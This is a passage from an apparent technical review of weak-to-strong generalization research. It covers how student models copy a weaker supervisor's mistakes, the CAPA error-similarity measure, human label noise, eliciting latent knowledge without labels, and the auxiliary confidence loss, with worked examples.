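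An earlier study, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), found a much weaker trend. With naive finetuning, agreement with the supervisor fell from 90% for the smallest student to 87% for the largest. These figures cover all test examples, so the drop could mean that the larger student corrected more of the supervisor's mistakes, got more questions wrong that the supervisor had answered correctly, or both.

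OpenAI's finding applies when the supervisor stays fixed while the student grows, but supervisors will probably also become more capable, which could work against the trend. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models in groups of similar accuracy. Even after adjusting for accuracy, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes than less capable ones. If supervisor and student improve together, they may share more mistakes even before the student trains on any weak labels, and the student is poorly placed to correct mistakes it shares.

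## Which kinds of mistakes students copy

Two equally accurate supervisors can teach a student very different things, depending on how easily the student can predict their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by replacing a small model's errors with artificial ones. Students gained little when the errors were easy to reproduce and much more when the errors were random.

### Errors that are easy or impossible to reproduce

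The first test used SciQ, the dataset of science questions. For each question, the researchers saved the numbers (features) that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes internally. They then trained only linear probes, classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

The supervisor's probe used only the first part of the list, while the student's probe used all of it. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by using the same weights and giving the extra features a weight of zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and gave hard labels to another 13,000. The team compared three kinds of labels:

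- **The supervisor's own labels.** The student did little better than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many mistakes.
- **Correct labels with random flips.** The researchers flipped enough labels to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became far more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.
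- **A mixture.** The researchers took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some at random. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

In the mixture, the student removed the random noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. PGR can make this look like a success. Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and someone flips a fifth of its labels at random. The noisy labels are right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A student that reproduces the supervisor's original labels scores 70%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR relative to the noisy labels is 29%, although it has not corrected any of the supervisor's original mistakes.

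### Equal accuracy, different patterns

Burns and colleagues then compared a real weak model's labels with artificial labels on other language datasets. They started from the correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where the ceiling model was least confident
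- where the ceiling model was right and most confident

PGR varied widely between these patterns, even though every set of labels was equally accurate. The students also learned some patterns much faster than others. With a real weak model's labels, a student often improved at first and then began to pick up the model's errors. When the errors were on long prompts, it picked them up much sooner, since it only had to learn to give the opposite answer on prompts above a certain length. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

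A small model's errors are therefore harder to learn than a length rule and easier to learn than noise, so there is a period in training when stopping early can help. That period would be much shorter for a simple, consistent bias. For example, a student might learn to favor longer answers almost immediately if human raters always did.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the most extreme test, the team added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by reading a single word. The table shows average PGR.

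| Training method | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The benefit of weak-to-strong training disappeared with naive finetuning. The confidence loss, which reinforces a student's own predictions, still helped noticeably on several tasks but only a little on average.

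The student had the same knowledge from pretraining in both versions of the task, so knowing the right answer did not stop it from copying a wrong one. Under human supervision, a model that can predict a person's answer from the question could use its own prediction as a similar shortcut. This shortcut would be less reliable than the one in this test, since the model would sometimes mispredict the person. Human supervision should therefore cause less copying than this test did, but it could still cause more than a small model's labels do.

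### Supervisors that make different mistakes from their students

Real supervisors also differ in how much their mistakes overlap with the student's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues measured this overlap before the student trained on weak labels. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), extends the adjusted agreement score from the previous section to multiple-choice questions and probabilities.

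For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. It equals the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. If every question has m options, the agreement expected from two independent models is

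expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then adjusts for chance as the earlier score does, by subtracting the expected agreement from the observed agreement and dividing by 1 minus the expected agreement. A higher score means that their mistakes are more alike, and a negative one means that they disagree more than chance would predict. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41. If their observed agreement is 0.70, CAPA is 0.49.

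Comparing probabilities instead of just top answers keeps tiny differences from looking large. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and a second gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but their probabilities are nearly the same. Their observed agreement is 0.50. The second model has almost the same agreement, 0.51, with a model that gives 99% and 1%, even though those two have the same top answer.

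Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more accuracy when their mistakes were less like their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a student that starts well below its supervisor has more to gain. After they adjusted for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained (both calculated here).

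The remaining correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that students gain more because their mistakes differ from their supervisor's. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable. Goel and colleagues also measured gains relative to the student's accuracy before training, so their result doesn't show that different mistakes raise PGR.

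A supervisor with different strengths can also raise the limit on a student's potential score. The usual ceiling model averaged 86.3%. If a student could answer every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right, it would score 89.2%. Against this higher ceiling, the students' PGR falls from 46% to 33% (calculated here). On new questions, the students used less of their supervisor's knowledge than on their training questions, and more often gave the answers they would have given before training.

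A student that starts out with different mistakes from its supervisor can still learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiment with long prompts, the student had no obvious reason to get them wrong before training, but it learned the error quickly. CAPA shows which mistakes two models already share, but not which new ones the student will learn easily.

Supervisors with different mistakes may also become harder to find as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two broad question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the finding with a different measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher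 for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or base architecture. However, better models may choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the other wrong answers.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

If students copy some errors and ignore others, the most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student. Li and Cai prove this for linear students trained to minimize squared error. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error splits exactly into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out. This gives

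supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

student's error = inherited error + the error it would make with correct labels.

Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This could happen if, for instance, the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error consists of parts of size 4 and 1. The student's error is then 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the larger part and 4 + 2 = 6 if it filters out the smaller part.

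The SciQ results fit this account, although those probes were trained with a different loss. The student had all of its supervisor's features, so it could represent all of the supervisor's errors and filtered out very few of them. Random flips followed no pattern in the features, so the student filtered out most of them.

Li and Cai also simulated a group of supervisors and compared their accuracy with their value to the student. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. The simulation does not show how often this happens with real language models. The mathematics experiment by Bao and colleagues is one sign that it can, since its fitted equations imply that a student gains more from the smaller of two equally accurate teachers.

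Choosing a good supervisor can also require some correct labels. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors make identical predictions on identical inputs, but the best way to weight the supervisors differs because the true answers differ. No amount of unlabeled data could distinguish the two situations. In their setting, the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on how complex the student is.

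### Would students copy human mistakes more easily?

Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate human supervisors more easily than today's students imitate small models, because pretraining teaches models to predict people. They conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor's labels will usually be less accurate after naive finetuning.

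Larger students tend to repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but this trend could reverse when the supervisor is human. A larger student can answer more questions correctly, and it may also be better at predicting what a person would say. Whether it copies more or fewer human mistakes depends on which of these abilities grows faster with size and which one training elicits.

Human labeling errors can lower an image classifier's accuracy more than artificial errors at the same rate. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with three workers for each photograph. They also generated artificial labels that confused the same categories equally often but ignored what each photograph looked like. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on each set. With entirely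 correct labels, it scored 92.9%.

| Source of labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per photograph | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With one worker per photograph, the artificial errors lowered accuracy by about two points and the human errors by about eight. People tend to mislabel photographs that are misleading or ambiguous, and the classifier can learn to make the same mistakes on similar photographs. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), a later analysis of the same labels, describes a tight cluster of deer photographs that workers often labeled as horses. The classifier learned some of these wrong labels as a general pattern,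 without having to memorize individual photographs.

The damage depends on the task and the training method. On a similar dataset with 100 categories, human errors lowered scores by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones. Some methods designed for faulty labels did about as well with human errors as with artificial ones, even on the original ten-category dataset.

Human errors are also hard to detect with pretrained language models. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compared models' losses on correct labels with their losses on several kinds of wrong ones. Artificial errors produced distinctly higher losses, but losses on human errors overlapped substantially with those on correct labels. Language models therefore often assign similar probability to human errors and correct labels, which may make the errors easier to learn. Some of the items may be ambiguous,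 in which case both labels are plausible.

Evidence also suggests that language models are not very good at predicting where people go wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models exam questions in medicine, English, reading and mathematics, along with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question would be for people. The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with actual difficulty. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Asking models to imagine being a weak student gave inconsistent results.

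Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at predicting human difficulties. However, in all five of their pairs of models from the same family and generation, the larger model had the higher average correlation. Qwen2.5, for example, rose from 0.24 with 7 billion parameters to 0.35 with 32 billion. Larger models may therefore predict human difficulties somewhat better, even though the newest models do not always do best.

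*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found no such increase in word puzzles. It compared models' misses on the New York Times Spelling Bee with results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. Among four Qwen models of different sizes, the correlation between human difficulty and the models' miss rates stayed between 0.28 and 0.30. This measures whether models miss the same words as people, not whether they can predict which words people will miss. Even a model that solved every puzzle could make those predictions.

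Neither study trained models on human answers, and such training might make models much better at predicting the labelers' answers. Both studies also measured how hard something is for people, but a student that copies a person's mistakes has to predict which wrong answer that person will give.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the situation of interest because it gives a strong model labels from less capable people. The task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% when its prompt included correctly labeled examples. With human-labeled examples, it fell well short of 80%. But people had labeled only 48 examples, with 53.8% accuracy, so the labels may have contained too little information about the task.

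The same team found that crowd workers' labels were also a poor guide to which chatbot responses are more helpful and harmless. A model trained on them did worse than one trained on labels it had generated itself, without human supervision. Human labels can therefore limit a strong model, but the team did not measure how many of the workers' mistakes the model repeated.

Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which third graders supervise a strong model. Researchers could train student models of several sizes on the children's labels and on labels from an equally accurate small model, then count how many of each supervisor's mistakes the students repeat. If larger students repeated fewer of the small model's mistakes but more of the children's, the favorable trend from 2023 would not hold for human supervision.

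## What the student already knew before training

Burns and colleagues think that weak labels mainly point to a concept the student already has. If so, the labels should work best when that concept is salient, or readily available to the student. Saliency has no agreed definition or measure. Researchers assess it indirectly, by checking how much of the ability prompting alone brings out and how easily a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal activity.

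### What a prompt brings out

Burns and colleagues wrote a short instruction for each of seven language tasks, which covered science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and ethical judgments. For science, they told the model that a question and an answer would follow, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instruction and the item. The five-shot prompt added five examples with correct labels. Neither test changed the model's weights.

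Most models did poorly on both tests, but accuracy rose steeply for the largest ones. With five examples, they were nearly as accurate on many tasks as models finetuned on correct labels. Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, far too few to specify how to judge a science answer, so the largest models must have had most of the ability already.

Accuracy was lower when a weak supervisor labeled the five examples in the prompt than when the labels were correct, and weaker supervisors led to worse results. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, only about one prompt in six will have five correct labels. Prompting with weak labels did worse than naive finetuning for smaller students but matched or beat it for the largest. Finetuning with the confidence loss usually did best.

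Examples can also help for reasons unrelated to their labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, gave Llama base models examples with random labels. On Alpaca, where the model picks the better of two chatbot responses, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy within a point of what several correctly labeled examples achieved, so seeing the format was enough. On GSM8K, where the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems, four randomly labeled examples added about ten points. But random labels never took accuracy above about 61%, while 16 correct labels took it to 68%, so the model also needed information about which answers were right.

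These results, like the 2026 comparison with untrained students, suggest that larger students recovered more on the language tasks partly because they already had more ability for training to bring out.

### What a linear probe can read

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Researchers can look for this information without changing the model by using a linear probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers the model's last layer computes. The concept is close to explicit in those numbers if the probe does well. If the probe does badly, the model may lack the concept or represent it in a more complicated way.

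Burns and colleagues compared several combinations of finetuning and probing on some of their language tasks.

| Finetuning of the model | Source of the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Weak labels | The model's own output | noticeably below 78% |
| Weak labels | Probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Correct labels | The model's own output | 82% |

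Even a probe trained on correct labels therefore could not recover all the right answers from the model's last layer before finetuning. Finetuning on weak labels closed six points of the ten-point gap between that probe and full finetuning on correct labels, even though some of the weak labels were wrong.

The student's own output is also a weighted sum of its last layer's numbers, because the team replaced the usual output layer with a linear classifier. The two middle rows of the table therefore differ only in how they weight the same numbers. Weak supervision made the true concept easier to read from the student's representations, but it left the student with output weights that reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes.

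This suggests that developers could improve weak supervision by finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more explicit, then looking for it with a method less prone to copying those labels' errors. The 78% probe doesn't do this by itself, since it needs correct labels. The comparison also has no student finetuned on random labels, so some of the six points may come from practice with the task's text rather than from information in the weak labels.

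Probes trained on weak labels have done poorly so far. EleutherAI trained two kinds of probe on the middle layer of a Llama 3 8B that had not been finetuned. It tried using the probes' predictions directly, relabeling the student's training data with them, and dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with the probes. All three methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though results varied widely between datasets. EleutherAI did not probe students already finetuned on weak labels, so it did not test the two-step approach.

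Probes trained without labels can find knowledge that prompting does not. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares the two methods on six datasets of human judgments and four model families. The probes matched human judgments significantly more often than prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Probes trained with labels did even better. A student that answers a prompt badly may therefore have knowledge that its answer doesn't show.

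Yao and colleagues tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well weak supervision will work, using models saved at successive points in pretraining. Over the first 50 saved versions, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the weakly supervised students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The models' loss on ordinary text accounted for 26% to 45%. Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and the two were about equal in the fourth.

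Probe accuracy's ability to predict student performance supports the saliency account less than it seems to. Yao and colleagues trained only a linear output layer on each student, so each student was almost a linear probe itself, trained on weak labels. Probe accuracy might predict less about a fully finetuned student, whose representations can change.

### Training without any labels

If labels only point to a concept, a model might be able to find the concept without them. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model. The score for a set of labels is

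α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model could guess each label from the others, as it could if they all followed one concept it understands. The penalty for contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as calling every statement true.

The search works like this:

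1. The method gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the current ones, and fixes any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
4. After labeling the whole set, it finetunes the model on the result.

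Llama models trained this way scored 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Training on correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%, respectively. Size seemed to help, since on TruthfulQA the 70-billion-parameter model nearly matched the score from training on correct labels, while the eight-billion-parameter model fell moderately short.

The errors in the self-generated labels also did less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the accuracy of the self-generated set, then put each set in a prompt. The self-generated labels worked much better. In OpenAI's experiments, however, random errors harmed students less than a weak supervisor's errors did. A model's own errors may be less harmful because they fit the concept it already has and don't pull it toward a new one.

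Shrivastava and colleagues found that simpler methods came close to the same results on some of these datasets. One of them, finetuning the model on its own zero-shot answers after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as finetuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. They also had trouble reproducing the original method. With the published code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. The TruthfulQA result may also be too high, because the consistency rule there grouped answers that were either all true or all false, so one obviously false answer could reveal that the others in its group were false.

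Other results show that labels can do more than draw out what the student already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues gained about ten points by finetuning on over ten times as many correct labels. The self-labeling methods gained less from the extra data, and usually nothing. Wen and colleagues also trained reward models from Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 comparisons, human labels gave better average accuracy than self-generated ones. On two difficult test sets, most of their reward models were near chance, but the one trained on these human labels reached 66%.

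Experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggest that weak labels can also pass on some of the supervisor's knowledge. Theoretical work allows for weak labels both to teach the student and to draw out what it already knows. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak labels can bring out a feature that pretraining has only roughly located. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that already has a hard skill and learns an easy one from its teacher.

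### Answers that may have been in the pretraining data

The language tasks may make weak supervision look easier than it will be for superhuman models. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions similar to SciQ's science questions in some form. People had written the answers, so the models had already seen human-level performance on the task. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and they suspect that it helps prompting more than finetuning. A superhuman model may not have seen such examples of its most important knowledge, so that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

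"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, to test whether weak supervision can work when the student hasn't seen the answers during pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, so they had never seen the category names or any other classification labels, and nobody could prompt them for an answer.

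AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs. The researchers used these labels to train a linear probe on each student's representations, then tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs. To measure the ceiling, they trained the probes on correct labels instead.

| Student | Supervisor | Weakly supervised student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
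| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen labeled answers in pretraining to do so. The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling. Its ceiling was 11.2 points higher than the other student's, but its weakly supervised score was only 3.5 points higher. This looks more like the chess results than the language results, but two students can't establish a trend, and these two also differed in architecture and in how long their probes trained.

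The test rules out leaked labels, but it doesn't involve superhuman knowledge. People can easily recognize most objects in photographs, and visual similarity alone may separate many of the categories. Judging whether a complicated program is safe might depend on knowledge that a model represents much less explicitly.

Work since 2023 has not settled how much leakage matters for language tasks. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, so they offered indirect arguments against leakage. One was that the base models scored close to chance on the benchmarks with a zero-shot prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues weakened this argument by finding a stray space at the end of the original prompts that may have lowered scores. On the task of guessing a blogger's gender, they measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original study.

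The production data that Wen and colleagues used to train a chat assistant provides a stronger argument, because it was not in Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining data. The assistant trained using a reward model built on self-generated labels matched, on average, one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Although the exact comparisons were new to the model, its pretraining data probably included a great deal about what makes a response helpful.

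The experiments with partly pretrained models can't separate the two explanations. More pretraining improves a model's representations, but it also makes the model more likely to have been trained on text that resembles the test.

### When the most available concept is the wrong one

A student that falls back on its most salient concept will be right only if that is the concept its developers want. To show this, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Without labels, it could not discover this arbitrary preference, and it scored no better than chance.

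A model that confidently applies a different concept is a more worrying failure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which correctness competed with other features. One test used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. These methods included a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, so correct labels on easy examples did not solve the problem.

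Canavan and colleagues found that some distracting features did more harm than others. In a version of GSM8K, they randomly chose one of two solutions and added a note that a character agreed with it. This cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

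They did not test weak-to-strong training, which has an advantage here because even flawed labels are evidence about the intended concept. We can estimate how much these labels help by using EleutherAI's comparison of pretraining to a Bayesian prior. Suppose each label has a 70% chance of matching the concept behind the labels, whichever concept that is. A label that fits one concept but not another then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

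Suppose that 70 of 100 weak labels match the truth and 50 match political leaning. The truth's 20-label advantage multiplies its odds by about 23 million, which would outweigh even a strong prior preference for political leaning. But if the supervisor shares many popular misconceptions, 75 of its labels might match what most people believe. The labels then favor popular belief over the truth by about 69 to 1, and more labels of the same kind increase those odds. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows that weak labels are much better at ruling out irrelevant concepts than at ruling out concepts that resemble the supervisor's mistakes.

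Pretraining may not favor the truth in such cases either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice, because it comes closest to the process that generated the data. But people who repeat popular misconceptions wrote much of that data, so "what people say" may be at least as salient to the model as "what is true".

Repeated self-labeling makes the student depend even more on its prior, because the prior affects every round while the weak labels directly influence only the first. EleutherAI therefore expects that many rounds might lead to the most salient function, even one unrelated to the task, but it ran only two rounds, too few to test this. Shrivastava and colleagues saw some models collapse to about 50–55% accuracy when they kept generating new labels during finetuning. This shows that self-labeling can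 drift away from the task, but they did not identify whether the models had learned a salient concept instead.

Developers might not notice such a failure, because a student's confidence is a poor warning sign. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, none of the methods produced much higher confidence on the mathematics than on the opinions. EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong training needs a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, so that developers can check which concept the student learned.

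A small set of expert-labeled questions would be enough to catch an obvious mistake. On 100 balanced yes-or-no questions, a student that follows an unrelated concept would score about 50%, give or take five points, while one that has learned the task might score 80%. But experts can write reliable labels only for questions they can answer. A student that gives true answers to those questions, but popular or convincing answers to harder ones, would also pass.

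## What the auxiliary confidence loss changes

A large student can often answer a question correctly before training, but naive finetuning pulls it toward the supervisor's wrong label. Burns and colleagues tried to limit this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. On the language tasks, this auxiliary confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. Later tests with much smaller students showed modest, uneven benefits.

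### The formula

The loss for one yes-or-no example is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t).

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", f_w is the supervisor's probability (the soft weak label), and CE is the same cross-entropy that naive finetuning uses. The loss adds f̂_t, the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 ("yes") if f is above a threshold t and 0 ("no") if it isn't. The weight α sets how much that prediction counts. When α is 0, the formula is the same as naive finetuning.

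Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This warm-up lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers carry much weight in the loss.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t).

Training with the confidence loss is ordinary finetuning on an altered label, which blends the supervisor's probability with the student's current answer. The label can change during training as the student's answer changes. Researchers had already used similar methods to cope with faulty labels and to learn from unlabeled data.

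### The effect on a single example

Suppose the right answer is "no". The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, and the supervisor gives it 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's hardened prediction is 0. Training moves the student's probability toward the blended target, which depends on α.

| α | Target | Effect on the student's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.70 | rises toward the supervisor |
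| 0.5 | 0.35 | rises, but much less |
| 0.71 | 0.20 | stays the same |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | falls slightly |

The balance point is α ≈ 0.71, the solution to (1 − α) × 0.7 = 0.2. Above that value, the student becomes more confident in its answer despite the label.

Now suppose the right answer is "yes", so the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. Nothing in the table changes, because the loss doesn't depend on the right answer. With α at 0.75, training makes the student slightly more confident in its wrong answer. Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, the target would be only 0.24, and the student would still answer "no".

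Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label alone cannot reverse the student's answer on an example. If the student answers "no", the highest possible target is 1 − α, which is then at most 0.5. Training on other examples can still change the answer, since all of them adjust the same weights. But a label is most likely to correct the student directly while α is low. For the largest students, α passed 0.5 after about 13% of training.

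Favoring the student's answers over the weak labels helps only if the student is right more often when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the student is right on 20 of these, using its answers corrects 20 labels and makes 10 wrong. If it is right on only 10, using its answers corrects 10 and makes 20 wrong. On yes-or-no questions, then, the student's answers are a better training signal than the weak labels exactly when the student is already more accurate than its supervisor.

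### Why half the answers have to be "yes"

A fixed threshold of 0.5 could fail badly early in training. If the student gave every example a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, all of them would count as "yes", and the loss would reinforce that. Burns and colleagues instead reset the threshold for each batch of 32 examples so that exactly half counted as "yes". In this example, the threshold would fall somewhere in the middle of the student's range, and the loss would push the lower half toward "no".

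This rule relies on knowing that each answer is equally common, which the researchers ensured by balancing every dataset. It made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it improved results significantly in a few settings.

The rule also introduces some mistakes, because a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 examples whose correct answer is "yes". Even if the student ranked every example perfectly, the rule would mislabel about 2.2 examples per batch, or 7% (calculated here). These would be the examples closest to the threshold. In a batch of 16, the rule would mislabel about 10%.

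The damage would be much greater on an unbalanced task. If only a tenth of the programs in a dataset were unsafe, a rule that labeled half the dataset unsafe would be wrong about at least 40% of the programs. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions in such cases. The threshold would then depend on the supervisor's biases, and it would be too high if the supervisor missed most unsafe programs.

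### Results in 2023

The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but far better when the student was much larger. On many datasets, even with the smallest supervisors, the student recovered nearly all of the performance gap between its supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The loss had little effect or hurt performance on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels.

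One would expect this pattern if the loss helps only when the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. A student slightly larger than its supervisor can correct few of the supervisor's errors, while the largest students could do many of these tasks with a short prompt. But the largest students also trained with a higher α, which may explain some of their advantage.

With the auxiliary confidence loss, students also agreed with their supervisor significantly less often, mostly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. This suggests that the loss did more than make students less responsive to their labels, since that alone would have made them disagree with the supervisor's right answers about as often as with its wrong ones.

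Overfitting to the weak labels also shrank with the confidence loss. When students were much larger than their supervisors, naive finetuning gave about 15 points more PGR if training stopped at the point of highest true accuracy rather than the point of highest agreement with held-out weak labels. With the confidence loss, the difference was about 5 points. Some of this decline may reflect a lack of room for improvement, since students trained with the loss had less of the performance gap left to recover.

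The loss did not remove the danger of imitation, since it helped little when the supervisor's answer appeared in the prompt.

### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues tried two simpler loss terms that push the student's probability away from 0.5. One rewards its squared distance from 0.5, and the other penalizes entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. Both helped in early tests with linear probes but generally did worse than the main loss when the researchers finetuned the whole model. They also gave poor results on unbalanced data.

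One difference is that the main loss pushes undecided predictions firmly toward 0 or 1, while the entropy penalty mostly strengthens predictions that already clearly favor one answer. Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.45. The hardened prediction is 0, so the main loss pushes the student's log-odds down with a strength of 0.45. The entropy penalty pushes with a strength of only 0.05, because entropy is nearly flat around 0.5. At a probability of 0.2, the two are about equally strong.

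Another variant, the product loss, multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. For a student at 0.2 and a supervisor at 0.7, the target is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37.

Bayes' rule gives the same number if both answers are equally common and the two models' predictions are independent evidence. The target is always closer to the supervisor's answer than the student's current prediction is, so the product loss never pushes the student away from that answer and only weakens the pull toward it when the student is confident. For example, a student that predicts 0.02 would have a target of 0.05, compared with 0.7 under naive finetuning.

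In early experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss. It has the advantage of treating each example separately, so it can be used without knowing how common each answer is.

EleutherAI tested the entropy penalty in its replication, along with a "confidence window" that drops an example from training whenever the student is confident about it. The window keeps the labels on those examples from changing the student's answers, but doesn't reinforce the answers. Neither method was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

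### Tests on smaller open models

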